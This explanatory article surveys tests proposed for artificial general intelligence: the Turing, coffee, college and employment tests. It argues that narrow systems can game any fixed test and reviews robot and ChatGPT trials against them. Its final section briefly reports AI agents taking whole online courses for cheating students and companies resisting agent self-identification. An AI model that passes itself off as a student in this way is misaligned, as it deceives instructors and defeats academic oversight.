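# The coffee, college and employment tests for artificial general intelligence, and why any fixed test can be gamed

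## What a test for artificial general intelligence is meant to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most or all cognitive tasks, including tasks its builders never had in mind. A narrow system does well at the tasks its builders made or tuned it for but cannot apply that skill to other tasks. A chess program is narrow, and so is a program that only reads X-rays, however well it reads them. Several large companies have made AGI their goal, and people disagree about how close it is, so some researchers have tried to name one visible achievement that would show it has arrived: making coffee in a stranger's kitchen, earning a university degree, or doing the jobs that employers pay people for. Critics answer that a builder who knows the achievement in advance can design a narrow system specifically for it.

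### What counts as general

According to Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg coined the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2001 for a book by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, unaware that Mark Gubrud had already used it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell explains in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* that the term caught on among researchers who felt their field had narrowed to teaching computers single tasks, such as games, and who wanted to return to the older goal of a broadly capable machine. Joanna Bryson, who worked in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative that divided colleagues into those doing meaningful work and those wasting their time.

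More definitions have appeared since. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Surveys of experts often use the term "high-level machine intelligence" for systems that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. These definitions may not cover the same systems. For example, a system could do most paid work better than people do and still fall short of a well-educated adult on long-term memory.

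As a result, some disputes about AGI can't be settled by any amount of evidence about the machine. In 2023, a Microsoft team announced that the language model GPT-4 showed "sparks" of AGI. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that people largely agreed on what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted. Similarly, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) traces much of the apparent disagreement among forecasters over when AGI will arrive to differences in what they mean by it.

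Some object to the word "general". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human abilities cover only a small part of what an intelligence might do, so a definition based on them is not general. The psychologist Alison Gopnik goes further and denies that general intelligence exists, in machines or in people, because different problems call for different abilities and some of those abilities conflict. Both objections have merit, but neither has displaced humans as the standard, probably because people are the only example of broad competence anyone can study. The coffee, college and employment tests all rely on that standard.

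A system can have many skills without being general. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group concerned with the risks of advanced AI, illustrated this in MIRI's *What is AGI?* in 2013. He imagined a team combining the best narrow programs in existence into a "Kludge AI", which would be superhuman at a few tasks, mediocre at some and terrible at most. He concedes that this describes most human beings too. Looking for the correlations between abilities that psychologists find in people would not distinguish the kludge from a general system either, since extra hardware would improve many of its skills together and produce a similar pattern. He argues that the kludge would lack the capacity to solve more or less arbitrary problems in more or less arbitrary surroundings, and to use in one domain what it had learned in another. A test for AGI has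 to detect that capacity, which is difficult because it shows only when the system faces a task that nobody prepared it for.

### Turing's substitute for a definition

An operational definition states what observable result would count as having a property. For example, a university might define fluency in French as passing a certain oral examination. People who accept the definition can check for that result instead of arguing about what the word means.

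*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question "Can machines think?" with a test that became the model for all later attempts. Turing, a British mathematician, thought it absurd to settle the question by surveying how people use the word "think". He instead described a party game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked whether the interrogator would go wrong as often if a machine took the man's part. In the version that became standard, a judge holds a typed conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell them apart. The judge may bring up any topic, and only the answers count, however the machine produces them. Chatbots have since passed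 versions of this test.

In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, a survey of alternatives to the Turing test, Legg and Hutter (2007) call Turing's move clever but complain that the resulting test tells us almost nothing about what intelligence is. The later proposals have the same limitation. A robot that makes coffee in a strange house may well be intelligent, but making coffee does not show what its intelligence consists of.

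### Confirming arrival and measuring progress

People want a test for artificial general intelligence (AGI) to do two things. The first is to confirm that AGI has arrived, with a result that would convince a reasonable person. The second is to measure progress, by showing whether this year's system is better than last year's and how far each is from the goal.

The Turing test serves the first purpose but is nearly useless for the second. Its only outcomes are pass and fail, and for decades every serious candidate failed, which gave researchers little guidance about what to do next. Legg and Hutter describe an alternative proposed by Matt Mahoney, which replaces conversation with text compression. To compress text well, a program must predict which characters are likely to come next, and good prediction draws on grammar, facts about the world and the course of an argument. In 2007 the best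 programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English and people needed about 1, so researchers could measure how far programs lagged behind. But Legg and Hutter note that it is unclear whether a powerful compressor could easily be turned into a general-purpose intelligence.

Their own proposal takes "general" literally. They score an agent (a program that acts and receives rewards) by its performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, giving more weight to the simpler ones:

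$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of environments, $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces that environment. Each extra bit of program length halves the environment's weight in the score. The score doesn't use human performance as a standard, and it covers agents from the very simple to the superhuman. But no program can compute $K$ in general, so anyone who wants to run the test has to approximate it and use a sample of environments. The formula also doesn't set a threshold for AGI, so somebody would have to choose one.

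More recent scales are easier to use. *A Definition of AGI* divides cognition into ten domains taken from research on human abilities, adapts psychologists' tests of people, and reports a percentage. GPT-4 scored 27% and its 2025 successor, GPT-5, scored 57%. In 2023, a Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris had proposed levels from "emerging" to "superhuman", but did not specify which tasks should determine a system's level or how many tasks make a system general. Scales like these suit people who suspect that AGI will arrive gradually. Sam Altman of OpenAI has said that he no longer thinks of AGI as a moment in time. If he is right, no test can identify the date AGI arrives, and a test can at most show that a system has reached an agreed level.

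### False passes and false fails

A test meant to confirm general intelligence can produce a false pass, when a system that lacks general intelligence passes, or a false fail, when a system that has it fails. Philosophers have criticized the Turing test on both grounds, usually by arguing that passing is not sufficient or not necessary for intelligence. Ned Block and John Searle argued that it is not sufficient, since a machine might, in principle, draw its replies from an enormous stored table without working anything out. The more common objection is that passing is not necessary. A machine has to imitate a human being to pass, down to typing errors and slow arithmetic, so a brilliant machine that did not pretend to be human would fail. Even people can fail, and Legg and Hutter mention a contest in which a judge mistook a human participant for a machine because, the judge explained, no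 human being would know that much about Shakespeare.

When a test is used to confirm that a system is generally intelligent, a false pass is worse than a false fail. A false pass leads people to announce something that has not happened, while a false fail delays recognition of a general system and may be corrected by a second test. False passes are also more likely than false fails when narrow systems greatly outnumber general ones. Suppose that one candidate in a hundred is general, that every general system passes, and that 5% of narrow systems also pass. Out of 10,000 candidates, 100 general systems and 495 narrow ones would pass. Only about one pass in six would be correct, even though the test rejects 95% of narrow systems, and none would be correct if general systems did not exist yet.

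### Chess as the first warning

Long before anyone spoke of AGI, researchers had chess as a candidate for the decisive achievement. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon, three founders of the field, called it the intellectual game par excellence and wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". They also cautioned that there might be a trick, a device as different from human thinking as the wheel is from the leg. It would be very effective and perhaps very simple, but it would not help anyone understand the mind. They saw no such device in sight, but their caution later proved more accurate than their prediction.

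In 1976 the mathematician I. J. Good still held that a chess program of grandmaster strength would bring us "within an ace of" machine ultra-intelligence, by which he meant a machine far beyond any human mind. MIRI reprints both predictions. But the historian Thomas Haigh says in Live Science's *What Is Intelligence?* that by the 1970s it was clear that the techniques behind ever stronger chess programs had nothing to do with general intelligence.

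Chess programs relied mainly on search. A program builds a tree of its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own replies to those and so on. It scores the positions at the ends of the branches and works backwards, assuming that each side picks its best move. A typical game between masters offers about 38 legal moves at each of some 84 turns, so no machine can follow every line to the end. The program looks as far ahead as its speed allows and estimates how good the resulting positions are. Computers got much better at chess, but fewer and fewer people took an interest. Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, a history of the subject, argues that this brute-force method won tournaments but drew researchers away from ideas that might have applied to other problems.

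In May 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who built the machine, report in *Deep Blue* that it had 30 ordinary processors and 480 special chess chips, and that it examined an average of 126 million positions a second in its longer searches during the match. Each chip generated moves with an eight-by-eight array of circuits. Another part of the chip scored positions on some 8,000 features, and the team could not add a feature once the hardware was finished. Kasparov had beaten an earlier version 4–2 the year before, and the team spent most of the time between the matches designing and tuning a new scoring function, partly to fix weaknesses that his games had exposed.

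None of this was useful for anything else, so the system had passed chess as a test of general intelligence without having general intelligence. Murray Campbell told AI Business' *25 Years Ago Today* (2022) that if the rules of chess changed even a little, the team would have to build a new system.

Claude Shannon, who wrote the first article on programming a computer to play chess, predicted in 1950 that a successful program would force people either to admit that machines could think or to restrict what they meant by thinking. People chose to restrict it, and dropped chess as a test once a machine had passed. That decision seems fair rather than vain, because a machine that cannot cope with a small change in the rules of its only game is not general under any definition now in use.

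The mistake was to apply to machines an inference that works tolerably well for people. A person learns chess with the same brain that handles everything else, so strong play is some evidence of wider ability, but a machine may play chess using a component that does nothing else. Legg and Hutter make the same point about IQ tests, which rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not just a collection of special routines for number sequences and verbal analogies. That assumption is safe for a human, or even an ape, but a computer that violated it might get a respectable score and be nearly useless at anything outside the test.

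Muehlhauser writes that if he had been a researcher in the 1960s, he might have taken a self-driving car as a sign of AGI, because it has to act quickly and on its own in the messy real world. Google's car managed this with what he calls "cheats", especially a highly precise map of the roads made in advance.

### The coffee, college and employment tests

The three proposals that people now cite most often replace the game with tasks from ordinary life. In the coffee test, which Goertzel and colleagues took from a remark by Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a robot goes into an unfamiliar, average American house and works out how to make coffee. In Goertzel's robot college student test, a machine enrols at a university, takes classes as people do and earns its degree. Nils Nilsson, another of AI's early researchers, proposed the employment test, in which AI programs have to be able to do the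 economically important jobs that people now do. His name is sometimes misspelled "Nielsen" in connection with the test.

Muehlhauser's MIRI post ranked these tests from easiest to hardest: the Turing test, coffee, college, employment. His demanding version of the Turing test used the expected conditions for Hugh Loebner's $100,000 prize, under which a program would have to fool half the judges over thirty minutes of free conversation and also interpret sound and pictures. He leaned towards the employment test as his own working definition and expected to replace it within twenty years. He called the order only "apparent", and rightly, since he had no trials to base it on. Even if the order is correct, a hard test confirms general intelligence only if there is no easier way to pass it than by being general. Beating the world chess champion was hard enough to take almost forty years from the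 prediction of 1958, yet a narrow machine did it.

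## The coffee test

The idea for the coffee test came from someone who thought no robot would ever pass it.

### Wozniak's doubt

In July 2007, Steve Wozniak told an interviewer that intelligent machines were coming, though very slowly. PC World published the interview on 19 July, according to MIRI. Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post from four days later, quotes him at length. Wozniak said each robot would do one thing well, "but we never will see a robot that makes a cup ..."

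Steve Wozniak thought that making coffee draws on ten or twenty years of experience. A robot would have to get to the house, open the door properly, go the wrong way, turn back, find the kitchen and pick out something that might be a coffee machine. He said nobody could program all this, so the robot would have to learn it, partly by watching people. He also predicted that we would never have artificial intelligence. He was expressing doubt rather than proposing a test, although Digital Trends later credited him with one.

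The blogger objected that Wozniak had assumed that because the task is very complex, it can only be learned. Deep Blue didn't have to spend a lifetime learning chess as Kasparov did, because its programmers did the learning and wrote the results into the machine. The blogger thought the same method would work on any task, however complex, as long as people fully understood the problem in advance. This described how a machine without general intelligence might make the coffee, two years before anyone turned Wozniak's remark into a test. Much of the later argument is about whether anyone can understand a stranger's kitchen in advance.

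### From a remark to a test

The coffee test came out of the AGI Roadmap Workshop, which Ben Goertzel and the engineer Itamar Arel organized at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, in October 2009. According to *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's post on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology nonprofit, the group began by looking for tasks that a general intelligence could do and a hand-coded narrow program could not. Some defended the Turing test, but it seemed too hard, and it requires a machine to fool a judge as well as to be intelligent. The writer says they proposed the coffee test, which they call the Wozniak Test.

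The post is unsigned, but J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist and author, almost certainly wrote it. In another unsigned post on the same site, Foresight Institute's *AI*, the writer mentions terms "I introduced in Beyond AI", the title of Hall's book. Hall and eleven others also wrote the workshop's published roadmap, *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). The roadmap reprints most of the proposal almost word for word and presents it as one of seven scenarios for assessing AI. The other scenarios include learning unfamiliar video games and working through a primary school reading course.

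Hall had called the test a pons asinorum, the old name for an early proof in Euclid that weak students could not get past. Adams and his co-authors called it a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", meaning AGI with a body. But their roadmap treats it as a milestone on the way to human-level AI, and the final goal is Nilsson's broader one of automating most paid work. In his MIRI post, Muehlhauser went beyond treating the test as a milestone and wrote that "perhaps" we should consider a robot that passed it to have general intelligence.

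### What the robot has to do

The full protocol for the coffee test is more demanding than Goertzel's one-sentence version, which most people know. It starts outside the front door of a typical house or apartment and ends in a room other than the kitchen.

| Step | Main abilities it draws on |
|---|---|
| Find a doorbell or knocker, or knock | Vision, and knowing how visitors behave |
| Explain itself and enter once invited | Speech, and reading a social situation |
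| Find the kitchen | Navigation, and following directions or gestures |
| Find the coffee, a cup and the equipment | Recognizing objects, and common sense about where people keep things |
| Work out the equipment and brew | Physical reasoning, planning and fine control of the hands |
| Make the coffee to the householder's taste | Asking useful questions and acting on the answers |
| Serve it in another room | Carrying a hot liquid past people and furniture |

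The householder has agreed to the visit but has no connection with the team and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. This keeps the team from rehearsing in the kitchen or coaching the householder. The robot may ask questions, and will need to in order to find out how the householder takes their coffee, but nobody may physically help it.

Adams and colleagues also list five subtasks that make the test harder than it sounds:

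- The robot has to understand gestures that tell it to take a certain path, or know how to follow its guide, and know when each is appropriate.
- It must not collide with people, walls, furniture or pets.
- It must respond properly if it has knocked on the wrong door, if the householder is out, or if it is not welcome.
- It must be able to make do with incomplete or alternative equipment. A drip pot works without its top, for example, but a percolator does not.
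- It might learn such facts about pots by generalizing from what it has observed in other kitchens.

In some of these cases, the robot should not make coffee. For example, a robot that made coffee in the wrong house would fail, even if the coffee was excellent.

The protocol has no pass mark. The roadmap calls for a performance measure for every task but does not supply one here, so we don't know how many homes the robot must visit or how long it may take. The closest thing to a standard is a comparison with ten-year-olds, most of whom can make coffee with a little experience. Hall guessed that a week of practice in various homes would prepare a ten-year-old for the vast majority of kitchens. One success would fall far short of that standard. Even a robot that fails in one home out of four has about a 6% chance of succeeding in ten homes in a row.

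### Why one chore might be enough

The best argument for the test is that it requires a robot to coordinate many skills. Researchers in 2009 already had programs that recognized objects, understood some speech, planned routes and controlled arms, but each program worked on a problem that somebody had set up for it. In an unfamiliar house, nobody has done this, and the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them", as Adams and colleagues put it. Suppose the householder points to a cabinet, and the robot finds whole beans there but no grinder. It has to notice that the grinder is missing, think of where one might be, and decide when to give up and ask. A chess program never faces this difficulty, because the rules specify every piece and every legal move.

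Hall's second argument is that researchers had repeatedly misjudged which abilities were hard. Tim Tyler, a commenter on his posts, had objected that an intelligence test should not require building robot controllers, which is a separate and slow engineering problem, and that games and puzzles are purer tests. Hall replied in Foresight Institute's *Is Robo Habilis a gateway to Intelligence?* that AI researchers had believed much the same thing from the 1950s to the 1970s. They wrote programs that solved puzzles and did freshman calculus, and they expected vision and movement to be easy to add. But AI took three more decades to get even close to recognizing a dog in a picture, which a toddler can do. Hall thinks most of the mind's work happens below consciousness, in machinery that evolved to control a body, and that people build most of their abstract concepts from what this machinery has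 learned.

Several researchers at the workshop asked Hall whether a blind paraplegic isn't still intelligent. He agreed, and explained that such a person still has the mental machinery for controlling a body. This is a good answer if the question is what AI researchers ought to build, but it also implies that an intelligent being can fail the coffee test. A robot might also fail just because its fingers are clumsy. We can therefore conclude little from a failure, so the test's value depends on how much we can conclude from a pass.

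Digital Trends mentions a similar test, in which a machine has to assemble Ikea-style flat-pack furniture. This test is probably easier to prepare for, since every box of a given model holds the same parts and instructions.

### Would cheating cost too much?

Adams and colleagues claim that it would be "extremely difficult to cheat" on the coffee test. They accept that a team might take shortcuts, such as giving the robot a database of every coffeemaker on the market. But programming the hand movements for each one would be prohibitively expensive, because counters, containers and cups differ from house to house. They conclude that the only reasonably economical approach is to build a robot with general learning skills, which could learn any similar domestic chore.

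Hall's original Foresight Institute post includes a step in his argument that the published version leaves out. He admits that a team could hand-code most of the skills needed, but points out that "it would be much cheaper simply to build a coffeemaker into the robot!" He means that nobody who only wanted coffee would pay for all that programming. A team would spend the money only on a robot that could do many other things, and the economical way to get one is to build a robot that learns.

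The remark also suggests an easy way to cheat. A robot with its own coffeemaker and coffee could serve a cup in a strange house without understanding anything in the kitchen. This is harder to defend under the published protocol, which requires the robot to find "local" supplies and equipment, a word missing from Hall's post.

More seriously, the economic argument applies only to people who want value for money. A company might want to pass the test for publicity, and would then compare the cost with the value of the headlines. IBM had already made that kind of choice with Deep Blue. In the same post, Hall says AI was getting close to the point where talent and resources could produce any well-specified human skill, such as driving a car. His argument therefore works only if making coffee is a badly specified task. It is badly specified for a robot that arrives unprepared, but a team that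 has read the protocol can study thousands of kitchens beforehand.

Even if the economic argument succeeded, it would not establish that the robot has general intelligence. Its conclusion is that the robot could learn "any similar domestic chore", but a robot that learned to cook, clean and do laundry might still be unable to follow a legal argument or plan an experiment.

Goertzel himself had doubts about the coffee test. In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?*, Goertzel and Wigmore (2011) list it among several tests that a significant share of AGI researchers would expect a specially designed system to game, since a simpler narrow program may do better on any one task than an unfinished general one. Other researchers think each of these tests contains the crux of the AGI problem. Goertzel and Wigmore saw no way to tell who was right except to have many people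 try hard, for a long time, to pass the tests with narrow methods. Less than a year later, the roadmap that Goertzel co-wrote described the coffee test as extremely difficult to cheat.

In a comment on that post, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore said that a robot passing the test would interest him only if it could also show a history of learning up to that point. Goertzel replied that a team could fake the history by programming in the finished skill and having the robot reveal it gradually. He is right, but Loosemore's suggestion is still useful because the amount of practice matters a great deal, and Hall's ten-year-old needs about a week.

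Today's robots get far more practice than that, though Hall was right that builders would prefer learning to hand-coding. The Spokesman-Review's *Silicon Valley’s humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes a worker who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee to train humanoids. *Introducing Index*, from the robot maker Figure, describes an app through which people in 108 countries contribute 30 minutes of video every second, which would come to about 43,000 hours a day. Figure also pays attention to variety, and every 1,000 hours include 373 tasks and 116 environments.

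A robot trained this way might make coffee in almost any home because almost every home would resemble those in its training data. That would not be cheating, and the breadth of the data supports Hall's view that companies want robots that can do many chores. But its success would be weaker evidence of general intelligence than the same success after a week of practice.

### How far robots have come

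The research group Epoch AI excludes robots that follow scripts or have a remote operator when it assesses what autonomous robots can do. It judges the rest on reliability, speed, cost and how well they handle new places and objects. Excluding the same robots makes sense for the coffee test, because a robot with a human operator would be using the operator's intelligence to pass.

Several robots have managed the brewing step. In January 2024, Figure released a video of its humanoid Figure 01 putting a pod into a Keurig machine and starting it, which the company said took ten hours of training. The robot did not have to enter a home, search for supplies, ask about taste or serve the cup in another room, and one video doesn't show how often it succeeds.

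In 2025, Ruaridh Mon-Williams and colleagues described a more flexible system called ELLMER in Nature Machine Intelligence. The language model GPT-4 directed a robot arm, which used cameras and a force sensor to find a mug, make coffee and adjust when conditions changed. The arm worked in a laboratory and could not come to the door or carry the drink to another room. We cannot tell from this demonstration how often the system would succeed across many kitchens.

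Memo, a wheeled robot from Sunday Robotics, makes coffee by a harder method. Jacobs, in *The age of household robots might finally be here*, describes it filling an espresso machine's filter with ground coffee, pressing the coffee down, locking the filter into place, starting the machine and handing over the cup. Memo learned from household chores that workers recorded while wearing $400 sensor gloves. The demonstration did not include entering through the front door, searching a stranger's kitchen or a choice of drink, and it also came without a success rate.

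Simulation studies report success rates, and these are low for coffee. In *SLA* (2026), a robot-control model closed a drawer in 97.3% of trials, but set up a mug at the coffee machine in only 25.3% and served the mug in 61.3%, with 150 trials of each task. The model in *ZimaBlue* (2026) averaged 78.1% on basic kitchen tasks, but set up the mug in 44% of trials and prepared coffee, a longer task, in 22%, with 50 trials of each. These tests cover only the kitchen part of the protocol, but they suggest that a robot filmed making one good cup may fail in many other attempts.

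Other trials have tested robots in unfamiliar homes without asking them to make coffee. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence put robots running its π0.5 model into homes that were not in the training data and had them clean kitchens and bedrooms. The robots had to find and handle unfamiliar objects, but they did not have to introduce themselves or learn how someone likes their coffee. The company acknowledged that the model still made many mistakes.

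Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports on a larger trial that Figure has since published. In 2026, robots running its Helix 2.5 model tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 unfamiliar homes. They had practised these chores elsewhere but had no training in the 30 homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a version that had the same task-specific training but lacked the Index data. This is the best evidence so far that a robot can carry a household skill into a strange home, which is the coffee test's central condition. However, the trial did not include the conversation at the door or any step that involves coffee, and the robots failed far more often than Hall's ten-year-old would.

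Figure's earlier Helix 02 had completed a longer sequence in a kitchen. *US's Figure AI humanoid robot completes longest fully autonomous task* (Ngo, 2026) describes a four-minute demonstration in which Helix 02 unloaded a dishwasher, put the dishes away, reloaded the machine and started it, using 61 actions. The task combined walking with handling objects, as the coffee test does, but it was one demonstration of a set chore and didn't involve a householder or coffee.

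HomeBody, a system from Stanford and Caltech, comes closer to the coordination that Adams and his co-authors cared about. Berliner Zeitung's *Dieser KI-Roboter räumt eine fremde Küche auf* describes how it uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a model built mainly for work on computers, to direct a humanoid robot about 1.3 metres tall. The robot first explores the kitchen, and the system builds a digital copy that serves as its memory. Astra then chooses among five skills, such as grasping an object or opening a drawer, and decides where to use them. Ordinary software works out the arm movements. If a grasp fails, the robot tries a different grip or position, and if that fails too, Astra makes a new plan.

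In one task, the robot collected bags of coffee on the kitchen island and threw away spoiled cartons. In another, someone asked for their medication without saying where it was, and the robot searched its stored images, opened the right drawer and handed over the pills. It therefore completed some steps of the coffee test: exploring an unfamiliar kitchen, finding things and responding to a spoken request. It didn't come to a front door, use a coffee machine or serve a drink. The team has shown only these two tasks, in one laboratory kitchen, and has not established a success rate.

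HomeBody's weaknesses are mostly physical. Its finger motors overheat, and it stands still while Astra computes its next step. The newspaper also reports a separate test in which Astra used two robot arms to put a red block in a bowl in 19 of 20 attempts, but succeeded at a trickier task in only 2 of 20. Alex Gajewski, co-founder of the robotics lab Pantograph, argues in Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* that once robots are reliably dexterous, existing AI will be able to chain their movements into complex tasks. If he is right, the coordination that made the coffee test seem demanding is becoming the easier part, and the test may increasingly measure the quality of a robot's hands.

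**Meeting the householder.** The front door has received less attention. At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, robots competed to serve drinks without spilling them. The Business Times' *‘My ultimate dream is a bit like The Matrix’* mentions one robot that stopped hanging laundry to collect a package at the door, then went back to work. These tasks resemble the beginning and end of the protocol, but they took place in a convention hall, and the article gives no success rates.

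The robot makers AgiBot and Matrix Robotics say their machines can greet visitors and serve coffee. But Chris Matthieu of the robot camera maker RealSense says in the University of Georgia's *Robots pour cocktails and run marathons, but still can’t multitask* that most humanoids people see either have a remote operator or follow very specific paths.

Since late 2026, Tau Robotics has sent humanoid robots to clean the homes of selected customers in San Francisco for $30 an hour. The robots work in other people's homes, which few laboratory robots do. But a person at a central location steers each one, with some help from AI, as Maxam (2026) explains in *San Francisco residents can now book humanoid robots for regular home cleaning*. Because of that human control, even a perfect cup of coffee made by one of these robots would tell us very little about artificial intelligence.

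Nobody appears to have run the full test, from the front door to the served cup, with an autonomous robot in a stranger's home, but that could change quickly. In September 2025, the roboticist Benjie Holson published a set of household challenges for humanoids, including opening a door with a round knob and hanging up a dress shirt. He thought home robots were 15 years away, but robots beat his test within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. eWeek's *The Robot Olympics Put Household Chores to the Test* reports that Physical Intelligence had taken up his list as a public challenge. Holson's tasks were separate and known in advance, whereas the coffee test combines many tasks in a home the team has not seen. A convincing trial would need many such homes and a record of the team's training data and every failure.

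## The robot college student test

Ben Goertzel's own test replaces an hour in a stranger's kitchen with several years at a university.

### What the robot has to do

Goertzel described the test in New Scientist in 2012. In the passage MIRI quotes, he says he will accept that we have created artificial general intelligence when a robot can enrol in a human university, "take classes in the same way as humans, and get its degree". A year earlier, Goertzel and Wigmore had described the test as passing university while being "judged exactly the same way a human student would".

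Goertzel did not name a subject, a university or a minimum grade, so the details of the test depend on ordinary academic rules. Those rules usually require much more than passing exams. Students attend lectures and seminars, hand in coursework throughout the term, do laboratory experiments and finish projects with classmates who may not do their share. They also have to remember first-year calculus when a third-year course relies on it. A robot would have to do all this without its builders reprogramming it between courses for a new subject such as chemistry.

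The AGI roadmap that Goertzel wrote with Adams and colleagues helps explain why this test would be hard to fake. It lists conditions that they expect to weed out most narrow systems. For example, the system has to keep going for a long time, its success depends partly on other agents, and its tasks can be varied and new. It must also learn as it goes and take on new tasks without reprogramming. A traditional degree involves all of these conditions, but a three-hour exam on a known syllabus involves hardly any.

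The examiners grade only the robot's work, so it doesn't have to pass for human as a machine taking the Turing test does. Goertzel's wording leaves open whether they should know the work is a robot's. It would be better if they didn't, since a lecturer who hopes to see a milestone might grade generously.

*Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), a post on a blog about virtual humans, lists both Goertzel's test and a weaker one, the "On-Line Student Test," in which an AI takes an online course as an ordinary student would. The weaker test doesn't require a body and lasts for one course rather than a whole degree.

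### Credits as a measure of progress

In 2011 Goertzel and Wigmore conceded that tests for achieving artificial general intelligence were "not entirely straightforward" to create, but they saw "fairly obvious candidates", including this one. In *Artificial General Intelligence*, a survey of the field, Goertzel (2014) wrote that measures of final achievement may be "relatively straightforward", such as a robot that can graduate from elementary school or university. He found measures of partial progress "more controversial and problematic". One reason is that narrow programs have an advantage over unfinished general systems on any one task, which he and Wigmore called "tricky cognitive synergy".

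If Goertzel is right, an AI that has earned 60 of the 120 credits needed for a degree may be nowhere near halfway to general intelligence, because the methods it used may never earn it the rest. Credits would then be a poor measure of an AI's partial progress, even though they show how close a student is to a degree. This matters because nearly all the evidence so far comes from single exams and single courses.

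### An entrance exam and a philosophy class

In 2011, Japan's National Institute of Informatics began trying to build an AI that could get into the University of Tokyo by March 2022. The system, called the Todai robot, scored 511 out of 950 on the national entrance exam, against an average of 416. Digital Trends' *Robots can now get into college surpassing human scores on standardized tests* reports that this gave it an 80% chance of getting into one of 474 other universities. But the institute gave up on the University of Tokyo in 2016 because the system had trouble processing certain kinds of question, according to an Inside Higher Ed report reposted by the UCLA Faculty Association (2016). The project tested only admission. A person who does well on the entrance exam can probably follow the classes, but we could infer very little from the score about whether this machine could.

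In 2017, another robot, Bina48, did go to class, taking a 16-week course in the philosophy of love with 31 classmates at Notre Dame de Namur University in California. According to *Bina48 the Android Goes to College* (McKensie, 2017), it joined class discussions, gave a presentation with a student partner and debated students from another institution. Most later trials omit these social parts of college. However, Axios' *This robot went to college* (2017) reports that William Barry, who taught the class, had also worked with the robot's developers to prepare it. Bina48 finished with a grade of "superior quality", but this was a single course and the teacher had an interest in the robot's success.

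### ChatGPT takes an engineering course

ChatGPT's early results in college courses varied widely. *ChatGPT & Mechanical Engineering* (2023) summarizes several studies in which ChatGPT earned a B- in functional programming, narrowly passed introductory physics and could not pass introductory computer engineering because of the diagrams and hands-on labs. *Analyzing ChatGPT's Aptitude in an Introductory Computer Engineering Course* (2023) predicted that a system able to handle figures and diagrams would have a much better chance of passing.

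*A Preliminary Exploration of the Disruption of a Generative AI Systems* (2024) reports worse grades for ChatGPT on real university coursework, including 20 out of 100 in solid mechanics and 27 out of 100 on a hydraulic engineering exam. When a project required designing a truss to specific requirements with specific software, ChatGPT gave a general answer. In a sustainability course, it failed to analyze the assigned readings.

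Puthumanaillam, Bretl and Ornik (2025), in *The Lazy Student's Dream*, tested a whole semester's work. Their course was Aerospace Control Systems, which third-year aerospace students at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign have to take. They wanted to imitate a student who makes as little effort as possible, so they used the free version of ChatGPT, then based on GPT-4, and gave it the questions without expert help. The course had about 115 pieces of graded work, and they ran each question three times. They tried screenshots, retyped questions, and retyped questions preceded by the relevant lecture notes. The version with notes did best:

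| Part of the course | ChatGPT | Class average |
|---|---|---|
| Homework | 90.38% | 91.44% |
| Exams | 89.72% | 84.81% |
| Projects | 64.34% | 80.99% |
| Whole course | 82.24% | 84.99% |

ChatGPT and the average student both earned a B. ChatGPT did better than the class on exams, but the final exam consisted largely of variants of homework and midterm problems. It did much worse on the three projects, in which students wrote control software and justified their designs in a report. Its code did the basic job but handled errors poorly and didn't make the parts of a system work together well. Its reports contained jargon from well beyond the course and needlessly precise figures.

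The trial covered all the graded work but left out most of what it takes to be a student. The researchers chose the notes for each question, told ChatGPT when the homework software had marked an answer wrong, and formatted its answers. ChatGPT did not have to attend class, keep track of deadlines or work with anyone.

In August 2026, a committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) reported that AI could complete "almost" all written assignments for its undergraduates (Spitalniak, 2026, *AI can complete ‘almost’ all written assignments for MIT undergrads, report says*). The headline of Landymore (2026), *MIT Warns That AI Can Now Credibly Complete Pretty Much Any Undergrad*, omits the word "written", which matters because laboratory work and oral exams are not written assignments.

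### Agents that take the whole course

AI agents can operate a computer by themselves, so a researcher no longer needs to paste in the questions. The Indian Express' *AI agents are taking entire online courses for cheating students* describes students who hand over a semester's work with commands such as "log in and complete my quiz". The agents can watch recorded lectures, take tests, write papers and discuss the reading with classmates. Digital Trends' *AI agents are sitting through students’ online courses* adds that colleges have no sure way to block them, and that AI companies have resisted requests to make agents identify themselves.

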